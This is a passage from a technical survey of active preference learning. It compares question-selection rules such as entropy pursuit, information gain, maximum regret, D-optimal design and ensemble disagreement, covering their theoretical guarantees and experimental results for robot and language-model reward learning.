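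Greedy selection still has a weaker guarantee if the system knows every β_t, errors are independent, and it can ask any question at any position, including repeats. At each position, the greedy question gives at least as much information as the best fixed list's question for that position. By diminishing returns, the list's question would on average add no more after the whole greedy session than at its own position in that session. Adding the entire best list to the greedy session would therefore at most double the information, so greedy selection gets at least half as much as the best list. The 63% proof fails here because it assumes that every question in the best list can still be asked at its full value, and a tired person can no longer answer the early ones as accurately.

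Even the guarantee of one half disappears if some questions are more tiring than others. Suppose one question yields 0.72 bits but tires the person so much that they answer at random for the rest of the session, while ten others yield 0.71 bits each and have no such effect. In a session of ten questions, the greedy rule selects the tiring question first and gets about a tenth of the 7.1 bits available. With longer sessions, the fraction can get as close to zero as we like.

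Estimating β_t is also difficult. Even if we knew the correct answers, we would need about 49 early and 49 late answers from one person to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 75%. The system would have to learn the pattern from other people, but if two-thirds of people don't change, an average pattern would describe few individuals well.

Hess and colleagues consider it impractical to let the scale change between questions in a final model, and they found that doing so hardly affected the estimated trade-offs. For Danish commuters, for example, the estimated value of an hour's travel time was 55.5 kroner with a fixed scale and 53.4 with a changing one. But those estimates pool answers from hundreds of people who saw the questions in random order, so the effects of position tend to average out. A robot that learns from one person's answers to questions it chose greedily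 doesn't get this averaging.

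## What can still be proved for noisy comparisons over continuous rewards?

Some guarantees still hold for noisy answers and continuous reward weights if the person does not tire and the system correctly models how they answer. Each is narrower than the original greedy theorem, and the strongest requires a kind of noise that the Boltzmann choice model rules out.

### When greedy selection is exactly optimal

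In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) studied entropy pursuit, the rule that always asks the question with the largest information gain. They prove that under certain conditions, this rule reduces the entropy of the belief at least as much as any other policy over any number of questions, however far ahead the other policy plans.

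In their model, the weights w determine a correct answer to each question, namely the option with the higher reward. The person's actual answer depends only on which answer is correct. For example, they might answer correctly 90% of the time, whatever the two options are. Let u be the share of the belief under which the first option is better. The information gain is then

IG = h(0.9u + 0.1(1 − u)) − h(0.1)

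The second term is the same for every question, and the first is largest at u = 1/2. A question can therefore yield at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. This maximum is called the channel capacity, C. Since it does not depend on earlier answers, no policy can gain more than K·C bits from K questions. The greedy rule reaches this limit if it can always find a question that splits the belief evenly.

If the system is free to construct the options, it can always find a question that splits its belief in half. Each question divides the possible weights with a plane through the origin. Suppose 30% of the belief is in front of some plane. If we rotate the plane by half a turn, 70% is in front. The share changes smoothly, so it must pass through 50% during the rotation. The same argument applies to whatever belief the next answer produces, so an early question can't prevent a later one from splitting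 the belief evenly, and planning ahead brings no benefit.

The proof does not need adaptive submodularity, because the best available question is always worth exactly C. A particular question can still become more valuable after some answers, as query B did in the example with three rewards.

### The exact conditions

The theorem requires the following:

- The weights and the question determine the correct answer.
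- Given the correct answer, the person's actual answer does not depend on w or on earlier answers.
- The probabilities of the actual answers depend on which answer is correct. Otherwise the answers would carry no information.
- The belief has a density, so no exact w has positive probability.
- The system can construct options whose feature differences point in any direction. It is enough for the possible feature vectors to fill some small region of feature space.
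- Some question splits the belief in the ideal proportions.

Continuous weights made the identification bound infinite, but they are an advantage here. With a finite list of candidates, the share in front of a plane changes in jumps as the plane rotates, so it can skip 50%.

The condition on proportions always holds when errors are equally likely in both directions, but it can fail when the person leans towards one option. Suppose someone always picks the left option when it is better, but picks the right option only half the time when that one is better. The ideal question has a 60% chance that the left option is better, and it yields 0.322 bits. If the belief is symmetric around the origin, however, every plane splits it evenly, and the best question yields 0.311 bits. Pallone and colleagues show that greedy questions can still reduce entropy at a steady rate in such cases, though the proof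 of exact optimality no longer applies. (Their printed bound on the loss uses the smaller of two constants where the proof needs the larger.)

The theorem also covers questions with more than two options. Suppose the person gives the correct answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options, including the correct one. A two-option question then yields up to 0.39 bits and a three-option question up to 0.66, provided the extra option does not make the person guess more often.

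A candidate pool rarely contains a perfectly even split, but a nearly even one gives almost as much information. With a 10% error rate, a 40–60 split yields 0.512 bits, compared with 0.531 for an even split. If the pool always contains a question at least that balanced, greedy selection gets at least 96.5% of the information that any policy could get. This is much better than the 63% guarantee, which compares greedy selection only with the best fixed list. A large pool of robot trajectories may well contain such questions, since thousands of random queries can still divide a narrow belief.

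### Why the Boltzmann choice model is excluded

The Boltzmann choice model violates the condition that the actual answer depends on w only through the correct answer, because the error rate also depends on the size of the reward gap.

In the reaching-speed example, the questions "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" and "2 or 8 m/s?" would each provide 0.53 bits with a fixed error rate of 10%. Under the Boltzmann choice model, they provide 0.007 and 0.76 bits respectively. The theorem's freedom to construct options is less realistic than it looks, because with a fixed error rate only the direction of the feature difference matters, so the two trajectories could be too similar for anyone to tell apart.

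The value of the best question also stops being constant. As the belief narrows, w must lie close to any plane that splits the belief evenly, so the reward gaps in balanced questions shrink and the answers become noisier. The system's earlier questions affect how quickly this happens, so planning ahead can help again.

### What low entropy leaves out

Even when the theorem applies, low entropy does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the weights. Suppose two weights are unknown, each between 0 and 1, and a third is fixed. Ten error-free answers that each split the belief evenly leave 1/1,024 of the original square. The remaining region could be 1/32 wide in both directions, or 1/1,024 wide in one direction and still cover the full range in the other. Both regions have the same entropy, and entropy pursuit does not favor either because all even splits have the same score.

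Pallone and colleagues also examine how often the system would mispredict the person's choice among n random options. If H is the initial uncertainty about that choice, the error rate after K questions is at least

(H − K·C − 1) / log₂ n

With 16 equally likely options and C = 0.53, the bound gives at least 48% after two questions, but after six it is negative and so uninformative. For a choice between two options, it is never above zero. The bound shows that accurate prediction requires information about w, but it does not show that greedy information gain leads to accurate prediction.

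Their simulations are more encouraging. The simulations used 13,108 physics papers as the options and compared entropy pursuit with a greedy rule that directly minimises prediction error. Both rules chose from 15 randomly sampled papers at each step. The rules performed similarly on entropy and prediction error, but entropy pursuit needs much less computation.

### Keeping the logistic noise

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, keep noise that depends on the options. In their model, the person has an ideal point w in a d-dimensional space and tends to prefer whichever of two items, p and q, is closer to it. The probability of choosing p is

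1 / (1 + exp(−k(a · w − b))), where a = 2(p − q) and b = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

The noise constant k plays the role of β and may differ between pairs of items. Unlike the linear reward model, this model has an offset b, so the plane that separates the two answers doesn't have to pass through the origin. A linear reward takes the same form if one weight is already known. For example, if the weight on speed is fixed at 1, the difference in speed between two trajectories acts as the offset for the other weights.

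Ideally, the system would pick the question expected to leave the smallest squared error. To score one question this way, it would have to draw a new set of belief samples for each possible answer. Information gain needs only one set of samples for all the questions, but Canal and colleagues note that its performance is hard to bound. They therefore analyse a substitute, the equiprobable, largest-variance rule:

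1. Find the direction in which the belief about w has the largest variance.
2. Construct two items that differ in that direction.
3. Adjust the offset until both answers are equally likely.

The even split makes the answer hard to predict, and the large variance means that w is probably far from the dividing plane, where the person answers reliably. If σ is the standard deviation of a · w, the question is worth at least

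(1 − c) · [1 − h(1 / (1 + exp(−ckσ/2)))]

bits for any c between 0 and 1. At kσ = 10, the best choice of c guarantees 0.31 bits. If the belief is Gaussian, the true figure is about 0.81.

The largest-variance step also addresses the weakness in entropy pursuit, because it favours cutting a long, thin belief across its length.

### How few answers could be enough

Canal and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every way of choosing questions. If w is initially uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, the expected squared error after i answers is at least

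d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

The proof starts from the cube's entropy, which is 0. Each answer lowers the entropy by at most one bit in expectation, so after i answers it is at least −i on average. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all beliefs with the same covariance, so a belief with entropy −i can't be too concentrated. The squared error is the sum of the variances in all d directions, which is smallest for a given volume when the variances are equal.

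With four weights, the typical error (the square root of the bound) is at least 0.086 after ten answers and 0.015 after 20. With eight weights, these minimums are 0.29 and 0.12. Halving the minimum takes d more answers, where d is the number of weights. These figures assume that every answer provides a full bit of information, so errors will be larger with noisy answers.

For their own rule, they bound the expected number of answers needed to make the belief's volume small. They measure the volume by the determinant of the belief's covariance matrix, and the system stops when the d-th root of this determinant falls below ε. If the belief is equally wide in all directions, √ε is its standard deviation in each. The expected number of answers is

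O( d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (ε k_min²) )

Any rule needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) answers. When answers are error-free, the second term disappears and the rule is optimal up to a constant factor.

The number k_min is a lower limit on k‖a‖ for every question the system asks. In the Boltzmann notation, β times the length of the feature difference must be at least k_min. If β is fixed, this condition excludes pairs of nearly identical trajectories. It still allows questions in which both options have equal reward for this person, as long as their features differ enough.

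The second term shows how large the effect of noise can be. The product k_min√ε measures how reliably the person answers when w is one standard deviation from the dividing plane. Halving that standard deviation reduces ε to a quarter of its value, which more than quadruples the second term but adds only a fixed amount to the first.

Suppose there are four weights, √ε is 0.05 and k_min is 40, so someone one standard deviation from the plane answers correctly 88% of the time. The general lower limit is about nine answers, while the explicit constants in the proof give an upper limit of about 300,000. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of answers grows, but not for predicting how many a person must give.

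Canal and colleagues suspect that their lower bound lacks a noise penalty only because of their proof method, and a standard calculation supports this. Under logistic noise, each answer adds at most k²/4 to the total statistical information about w, where k now stands for the largest k‖a‖ allowed. So when there are many answers, reaching a volume of ε takes at least about 4d/(εk²) of them. At k = 4 in the same example, that is 400 answers instead of nine. Noise therefore does cause the 1/ε growth, although the penalty in their upper bound is larger than this calculation gives by a factor of order d log(1/ε).

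The theorem is also limited to the substitute rule, so it does not cover greedy information gain, and it assumes that the system can construct any dividing plane. For a fixed pool of items, the paper uses a weighted score that favours large variance and even splits, but this score has no such guarantee. The theorem bounds volume, and a small volume is necessary but not sufficient for a small squared error. In the paper's simulations, however, the pool version of the rule reduced squared error about as well as information gain did.

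### One question, followed by a recommendation

If the system only needs to recommend one good option, it can score a question by the expected reward of the option it would recommend after hearing the answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) show in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, when answers are error-free, the best set of k options to offer a person who will take their favourite is also the best k-option question to ask.

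The proof shows that the best question and the best set are worth the same. If the system asks about a set and recommends whichever option the person picks, the person gets their favourite from the set, so the question is worth at least as much as the set. Conversely, the recommendations the system would make after each possible answer to a question also form a set. A person choosing freely from that set would do at least as well as with the system's recommendation, so the best set is worth at least as much as the best question.

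The three merges from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose the weights on speed and distance are equally likely to be (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) or (0, 1). Without any questions, the moderate merge is the best recommendation, with an expected reward of 0.79. The best pair to offer is the fast merge and the cautious one, which together are worth 0.95. Asking the person to compare these two and recommending the one they pick also gives 0.95, and no other two-option question does better.

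The result holds approximately under the Boltzmann choice model. The expected loss from picking the worse of two options is the reward gap g times the probability of that mistake, g/(1 + exp(βg)), which is never more than 0.28/β. The best pair to offer is therefore within 0.28/β of the best two-option question, or 0.056 units of reward at β = 5.

This also makes the search easier. Adding options to a set has diminishing returns, so if rewards are never negative, a program can build the set greedily, one option at a time, and get at least 63% of the best set's value. This guarantee applies to choosing the options within one question, not to choosing a sequence of questions.

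The result does not cover longer sessions. The best question to ask immediately before a recommendation can be a poor first question in a series of ten. The expected gain in reward from one answer, a form of value of information, can be zero for every question even when several answers together would change the recommendation.

### Bounding the error directly

Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, avoids comparing a greedy rule with a best policy. It asks how accurate an estimate will be after a given set of questions. Let z be the difference between the two options' features, and measure reward in units that make β = 1. If the system asks question z a share λ_z of the time, the information per answer is the matrix

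H(λ) = Σ_z λ_z · p_z(1 − p_z) · z zᵀ

where p_z is the probability that the person picks the first option. After n answers, the errors in the estimated weights form an approximate ellipsoid around the true w, and its shape is given by the inverse of nH(λ). D-optimal design chooses the shares λ that make this ellipsoid as small as possible in volume. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance in any predicted reward gap.

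Since p_z depends on the unknown weights, many methods leave out the factor p_z(1 − p_z) when they compute λ. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1960 that the two designs then give the same shares. If κ is the smallest value of p_z(1 − p_z) in the pool, the variance of every estimated reward gap is at most about d/(κn) for large n. With four weights and κ = 0.2, the standard error of any gap is at most about 0.45 after 100 answers and 0.14 after 1,000.

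This bound does not contain p_min or need adaptive submodularity, but it does require a correct model of the person and independent errors when the system repeats a question. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee et al., 2024) applies D-optimal design to several kinds of feedback. Before any answers are collected, the method fixes how many times to ask each question. A fixed plan cannot adapt to the answers, but it does allow the system to randomise the order of the questions.

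Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that these standard designs optimize the wrong objective. They study reward models for language models, where each question shows a prompt with two responses. Their goal is to predict which response people prefer for every question in a finite pool, with an error probability of at most δ. This requires knowing only the sign of each reward gap, so the range of possible values for a gap matters only if it includes zero, regardless of its width.

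Their design therefore divides the variance of each predicted gap by the square of the true gap, and chooses shares λ to minimise the largest ratio:

ρ* = min_λ max_z [ zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (w · z)² ]

The system does not know w, so it works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal warm-up to get a first estimate. In each round, it then computes a design from the latest estimate, collects answers and drops every question whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero. At the end, it repeats all the questions from these rounds and fits the final weights to the new answers. It needs new answers because the confidence bound in the proof assumes that the questions were chosen without using the answers that the estimate is fitted to.

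The number of answers the method needs grows roughly as ρ* · log(1/δ), plus logarithmic factors and other terms. The paper also proves a lower limit on the number of answers for any method that is equally reliable on all problems of this type. For the logistic model, this limit is at least 8s · ρ* · ln(1/(2.4δ)), where s is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap in the pool. The factor 8s is 1.6 for a largest gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 5. The method is therefore nearly optimal only when the ρ* term dominates, and then up to a constant that depends on the size of the gaps.

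In small problems, it probably doesn't. With four weights, 100 questions, δ = 5% and a largest gap of 1, the formula puts the warm-up alone at more than 600,000 answers. The system must also be given a lower limit on p(1 − p) in advance.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule, which needs neither the warm-up nor this advance knowledge. It builds a confidence interval for each reward gap and asks the question with the largest value of

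half the width of the interval − |estimated gap|

The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. The paper proves an advantage in one example with d questions, each about a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A greedy rule that looks only at interval width asks all the questions almost equally often, so the number of answers it needs grows as d/ε². The new rule stops asking about a weight once its sign is clear, so the number grows as d + 1/ε². With eight weights and ε = 0.1, the greedy rule needs about nine times as many answers.

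The proof applies the confidence bound to questions chosen adaptively, but the bound does not cover such questions. This error is probably easy to fix in the example, because each question concerns only one weight and the earlier answers affect only how often the system repeats it. The example does not show that the rule is close to optimal in general.

### Are near-ties worth asking about?

Zhao and Jun consider near-ties informative, while Bıyık and colleagues favour information gain partly because it avoids them. Both assume logistic noise. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using one term for two kinds of question.

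In the formula for H(λ), each answer contributes p(1 − p) times z zᵀ, where z is the feature difference between the two trajectories. For a given z, the factor p(1 − p) is largest at an exact tie, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.045 at a reward gap of 3. The contribution also grows with the square of the length of z. Two trajectories that the person likes equally can therefore make an excellent question if they are very different, but not if they are nearly identical.

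For example, the question "2 or 8 m/s?" is informative at the start, even though it is an exact tie for a person whose favourite speed is 5 m/s. Choosing questions by information gain avoids only those that are near-ties for everyone, such as "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?"

A real conflict remains once the system knows the weights fairly well. Suppose it has to choose between two questions with these estimated reward gaps:

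| | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Chance that the sign is wrong | Information gain | Score with an interval of ±2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.6% | about 0.02 bits | −0.20 |
| Near-tie | 0.05 | 0.10 | 31% | about 0.002 bits | +0.15 |

Information gain selects the clear preference because its size is still uncertain and an answer would reveal more about w, whereas Zhao and Jun's greedy rule selects the near-tie because it is the only comparison whose sign is still in doubt.

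Which is better depends on the goal. If every wrong prediction in the pool counts equally, the system has to resolve the near-tie, and asking other questions may not resolve it. But if the true gap is 0.05, getting the sign right with 95% confidence takes about 3,900 answers to that question. A robot that chose the wrong option would lose only 0.05 units of reward, so it has little reason to ask.

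The noise model matters just as much. If the person had a fixed error rate of 10%, as in entropy pursuit, near-ties would be no harder to resolve than other questions. One answer that agreed with the estimate would raise the system's confidence in the sign from 69% to 95%.

### The results side by side

| Result | Noise | Rewards | Questions | Quantity bounded | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
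| Entropy pursuit | Error rate does not depend on w once the correct answer is known | Linear, continuous weights | Constructed freely | Entropy of the belief after any number of questions | The best policy, which it equals |
| Equiprobable, largest-variance rule | Logistic, with k‖a‖ at least k_min | Continuous ideal point | Constructed freely | Expected answers until the belief's volume is small | The fewest answers any rule could need at one bit each |
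| Best recommendation set | None, or Boltzmann with a loss of up to 0.28/β for two options | Any belief over rewards | Any set of k options that the system could recommend | Expected reward of the recommendation after one answer | The best single question |
| D-optimal design | Logistic, with p(1 − p) at least κ | Linear, continuous weights | Finite pool with repeats, fixed in advance | Error in the predicted reward gaps | None; the bound is on the error itself |
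| Zhao and Jun's design in rounds | Logistic, with a known lower limit on p(1 − p) | Linear, continuous weights | Finite pool with repeats and no exact ties | Answers until every predicted preference is correct with probability 1 − δ | A lower limit for any equally reliable method, up to a constant and extra terms |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | Logistic | Linear; one example with a small weight | One question per weight, with repeats | Answers until every sign is clear | A greedy rule that uses only interval widths |

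## What do preference-learning systems use instead, and how well does it work?

Designers of preference-learning systems rely on experiments instead of a theorem. In those experiments, information gain clearly does better than volume removal. The evidence that chosen questions beat random ones is weaker, especially when real people give the answers.

### The usual loop

A robot with a linear reward starts from a pool of several hundred thousand candidate queries and the feature difference of each. Bıyık and colleagues also rescaled every feature to have the same variance under random control inputs. Otherwise, a feature measured in large units could decide almost every comparison. The robot then works through five steps:

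1. It draws between 100 and 1,000 weight vectors from the current belief by Markov chain Monte Carlo.
2. It uses these samples to compute the information gain of every query in the pool.
3. It shows the person the query with the highest score.
4. It multiplies the belief at each w by the probability of the person's answer, then returns to step 1.
5. Every so often, it compares its predictions with answers that it has kept out of the learning.

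The questions for step 5 should come from a random sample of the situations in which the robot will work. A common score is the log-likelihood, which here is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual answer. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores −0.69. An answer to which the model assigned a probability of 1% contributes −4.6, so the score penalises overconfidence heavily. With 20 check questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a check on one person reveals only large errors.

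Some systems also accept "about equal" as an answer. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a minimum perceivable difference δ:

P(person picks ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(person picks ξ₁) · P(person picks ξ₂)

With δ = 1, a person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. Offering this answer also partly fixes volume removal. A query with identical trajectories removes 64% of the mass in expectation, slightly less than the 67% maximum for three answers, so it is no longer the best possible question.

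In simulations, the "about equal" option helped both objectives. Part of the benefit came from the information in those answers, since discarding them slowed learning in three of the four tasks. The option also helped when each simulated person had a different δ that the system had to learn.

### Disagreement between networks

Sampling from the belief about the reward is hard when the reward model is a neural network, because the belief covers thousands of weights. Many systems instead train several networks, often five, from different random starting points and treat them as samples from the belief. They then ask the question on which the networks' predicted choices vary most, a method called ensemble disagreement.

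*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) defines disagreement as the variance of the predicted choice, which does not account for how confident each network is. The table compares this variance with information gain for two questions put to five networks.

| Probability that each network gives to the first option | Variance of the predicted choice | Information gain (bits) |
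|---|---|---|
| 51%, 51%, 51%, 49%, 49% | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.16 | 0.49 |

A system that selects by disagreement asks the first question, even though every network predicts a near-tie. If it used the variance of the predicted probabilities instead, it would ask the second. Both methods take little compute, but unlike information gain, neither subtracts the randomness in the person's own answers.

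### Scoring by behaviour

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, object to information gain for a different reason. Users judge a robot by its behavior, not its weights. When they drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

Their rule considers pairs of weight vectors, w_P and w_Q, with their best trajectories P and Q. The regret of P under w_Q is the share of the best possible reward that the robot would lose by following P if w_Q were the true weights:

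regret(P, w_Q) = 1 − R(P, w_Q) / R(Q, w_Q)

The system asks the person to compare the P and Q with the largest value of

b(w_P) · b(w_Q) · [regret(P, w_Q) + regret(Q, w_P)]

Suppose that, for the three merges from earlier, the weights (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Choosing the fast merge when the cautious one is best loses 80% of the reward, and so does the opposite mistake, so this pair has a total regret of 1.6. The total for the fast and moderate merges is only 0.44, so the rule starts by comparing fast with cautious. If the probabilities later become 60%, 39% and 1%, it switches to comparing fast with moderate, because a cautious user is then very unlikely.

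This score does not measure how much the answer would change the belief. It also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the Boltzmann choice probabilities unchanged but reduces the regret from 80% to 40%. The ratio is undefined when the best reward is zero.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function*, by Ellis and co-authors, proposes a method closer to information gain. The method scores a question by how similar the remaining plausible rewards would be after each answer. The designer chooses the measure of similarity, such as whether two rewards rank trajectories in the same order. If the measure is whether two rewards have the same best merge, the system gains nothing by asking questions that only distinguish between weights that favour the fast merge. This saves questions if the merge is the only decision the robot will face, but the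 differences it ignores may matter in another task.

### Choosing a varied batch

To avoid near-duplicates in a batch, one of the methods of Biyik and colleagues uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets in which similar items rarely appear together. In its basic form, each question has a score q, each pair has a similarity s between 0 and 1, and the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from these numbers. For two questions the determinant is

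q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

Two questions with scores of 0.70 and 0.69 and a similarity of 0.95 have a determinant of 0.023. Replacing the second with a question that scores 0.40 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the first raises the determinant to 0.078, so the more varied pair ranks higher. For larger batches, finding the set with the largest determinant is itself NP-hard, so programs use approximations. The determinant's measure of variety also depends on the designer's similarity measure, which may not match how much the answers overlap in information.

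### Information gain against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two objectives on 100 random reward vectors in each of four simulated tasks. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the belief. Alignment rose faster with information gain in all four tasks, and also in the three where they repeated the test with a search over continuous trajectories instead of a pool. The simulated people made fewer mistakes under information gain, particularly in the first few questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

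They then tested real people. Fifteen participants took part in simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and 12 watched a Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm, reach for an object. Each person first ranked the features, described in plain language, which was meant to make their answers consistent. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced which question. The results were:

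- **Ease.** On a seven-point scale, people found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- **Indistinguishable options.** Volume removal produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart. The difference from information gain was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).
- **Final behaviour.** In the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward. They significantly preferred the one learned by information gain (p < 0.05). The Fetch task had no such comparison, because optimising the robot's trajectory would have taken too long.

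Everyone rated both methods, but the test for ease treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, so its p-value is less reliable than the others. The study confirms that volume removal's tendency to choose near-ties causes problems for real people. But it included no random questions, and volume removal is a weak baseline because it often shows people options they can't tell apart.

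### Maximum regret against information gain

Wilde and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials of ten questions each in three tasks. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann choice model, but the regret method assumed they were right 85% of the time on every question, so its model of them was slightly wrong. The path error in the table is the relative difference in cost or reward between the learned path and the best one.

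| Task | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, maximum regret | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 weights | 84% | 94% | Similar after ten questions; maximum regret ahead between questions 2 and 8 |
| Driving with extra features | 92% | 96% | Median of about 0.05 for information gain after ten questions; near 0 for maximum regret after eight |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | 99% | 99% | Mean of about 0.15 for information gain after eight questions; about 0.05 for maximum regret after five |

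In the first driving task, information gain learned more accurate weights but did not produce better behaviour. With 19 weights, the two methods estimated them equally badly, but maximum regret found the best path within five questions in nearly every trial. This supports the argument for scoring by behaviour, at least when the robot has to learn many weights from few answers.

In the driving tasks, information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while maximum regret used 200 paths that were each optimal for some weights. Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain the optimal paths made no difference in those tasks. In the mobile-robot task, random paths worked so poorly for information gain that the researchers gave both methods the same optimal paths.

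The higher rate of correct answers is harder to interpret. If every question split the belief evenly and had the same error rate, 94% accuracy would yield 0.67 bits per answer and 84% accuracy only 0.37. But people also answer correctly when one option is so bad that the system can already predict their answer. The rate therefore measures how easy the questions were rather than how much the system learned. Wilde and colleagues tested no real users and left a user study to future work.

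### Neural reward models

Zhou and Biyik tested whether active selection helps when the reward model is a neural network. Their own method avoids both an ensemble and sampling over the whole network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units each and so a few thousand weights, θ. It restricts the belief to 200 numbers, z:

θ = A z + θ*

The program first trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons. The trained weights are θ*, and the columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during training. The belief about z is a Gaussian. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter replaces the Boltzmann formula with a straight-line approximation near the current mean, then moves the mean in proportion to the difference between the answer, coded as 1 or 0, and the predicted probability. The program can draw 100 networks from this belief with little computation, and it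 never has to retrain on old answers.

The experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded motions of simulated robots that run, twirl a pen or move through mazes. In each run, the system asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short motion segments. A simulated annotator answered according to the Boltzmann choice model with β = 7, which made 5–15% of the answers wrong. Zhou and Biyik ran every method with questions chosen by information gain and with questions chosen at random, using 12 random seeds, and measured log-likelihood on 3,000 test questions. The table shows how much choosing by information gain raised this score compared with choosing at random, averaged over the whole run and normalised.

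| Method | How it represents the belief | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Markov chain Monte Carlo over the final layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace inference | A Gaussian over 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
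| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection helped the ensemble the most, but subspace inference still scored 0.05 higher when both used chosen questions. Choosing the questions added only 0.01 to subspace inference's score, so subspace inference with random questions would still beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04. In this experiment, a better way of representing the belief improved the score more than better questions did.

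Part of the ensemble's weakness came from having only five members. In a separate test with three runs per size, enlarging the ensemble from 5 to 100 networks raised its final log-likelihood from −0.52 to −0.31. Subspace inference scored between −0.29 and −0.22 regardless of the number of networks sampled.

The benefit of choosing questions also depended on the scoring rule. Zhou and Biyik tried replacing information gain with disagreement or with the entropy of the predicted answer, both of which can favour near-ties. With either rule, the two best learners, subspace inference and last-layer sampling, no longer did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

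They repeated the comparison with labels that crowd workers had given for the same 12 tasks. None of the five methods did better with information gain than with random questions, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward can't represent. The workers may also have based their choices on things the model leaves out, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Still, only the source of the labels had changed, so this is direct evidence that the simulated results may not carry over to human labels.

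Better prediction did not lead to better behaviour either. Zhou and Biyik used each learned reward to train a policy (a rule that picks the robot's actions) by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded motion instead of new trials. The policies from all the methods performed similarly, matching or doing slightly worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

Such a result can mean that the rewards were all good enough, or that the training hardly used them. If a dataset contains only expert motion, an algorithm can do well by copying it and ignoring the reward. Zhou and Biyik tested for this with a check from an earlier study by Shin, Dragan and Brown, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained one policy on the true reward and another with every reward set to zero. A task can distinguish good learned rewards from bad ones only if these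 two policies perform differently. In most of the 12 tasks, the policies trained on learned rewards performed better than the zero-reward policy and worse than the true-reward policy.

Zhou and Biyik also used data from real robot arms, turning records of success and failure into comparisons by always preferring the successful attempt, without asking people to compare them. Subspace inference and last-layer sampling learned best in this test. In another test, which used images in place of the robot's state, the effect of active selection varied across three tasks but was positive overall for subspace inference. Zhou and Biyik consider it unclear whether the method will work for reward models as large as current language models.

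### Comparisons of language-model responses

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* tests Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which favours questions whose preferred option is still in doubt, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. People had already labelled the dataset's pairs of responses, so each question was answered by revealing the recorded label. The reward model was a linear function of features from Gemma 2, a small language model whose 2 billion parameters stayed fixed.

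The program revealed labels in batches of 50, and Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved more slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling could therefore rank in either order, depending on how many labels had been revealed when they were compared.

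D-optimal design may slow down because it keeps reducing uncertainty about reward gaps whose sign is already clear, which is Zhao and Jun's more general criticism of such designs. They say the slowdown happens because the design doesn't use the answers, but the version they describe does use them to some extent, since it weights each question by p(1 − p) under the current estimate.

A second experiment tested whether the reward models selected better responses. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. Two larger reward models then judged the choices. At all three labelling budgets, both judges on average favoured the responses chosen with Zhao and Jun's rule over those from random selection and the other methods. However, some confidence intervals included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal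 design was among the smaller ones.

The reported percentages need some care, because they measure improvement relative to what the baseline itself gained over picking a response at random:

100 × (new method's score − baseline's score) / (baseline's score − random response's score)

Suppose a random response scores 0. If the baseline scores 0.02 and the new method scores 0.04, the improvement is 100%. If they score 0.20 and 0.22, the improvement is 10%, although the difference in quality is the same.

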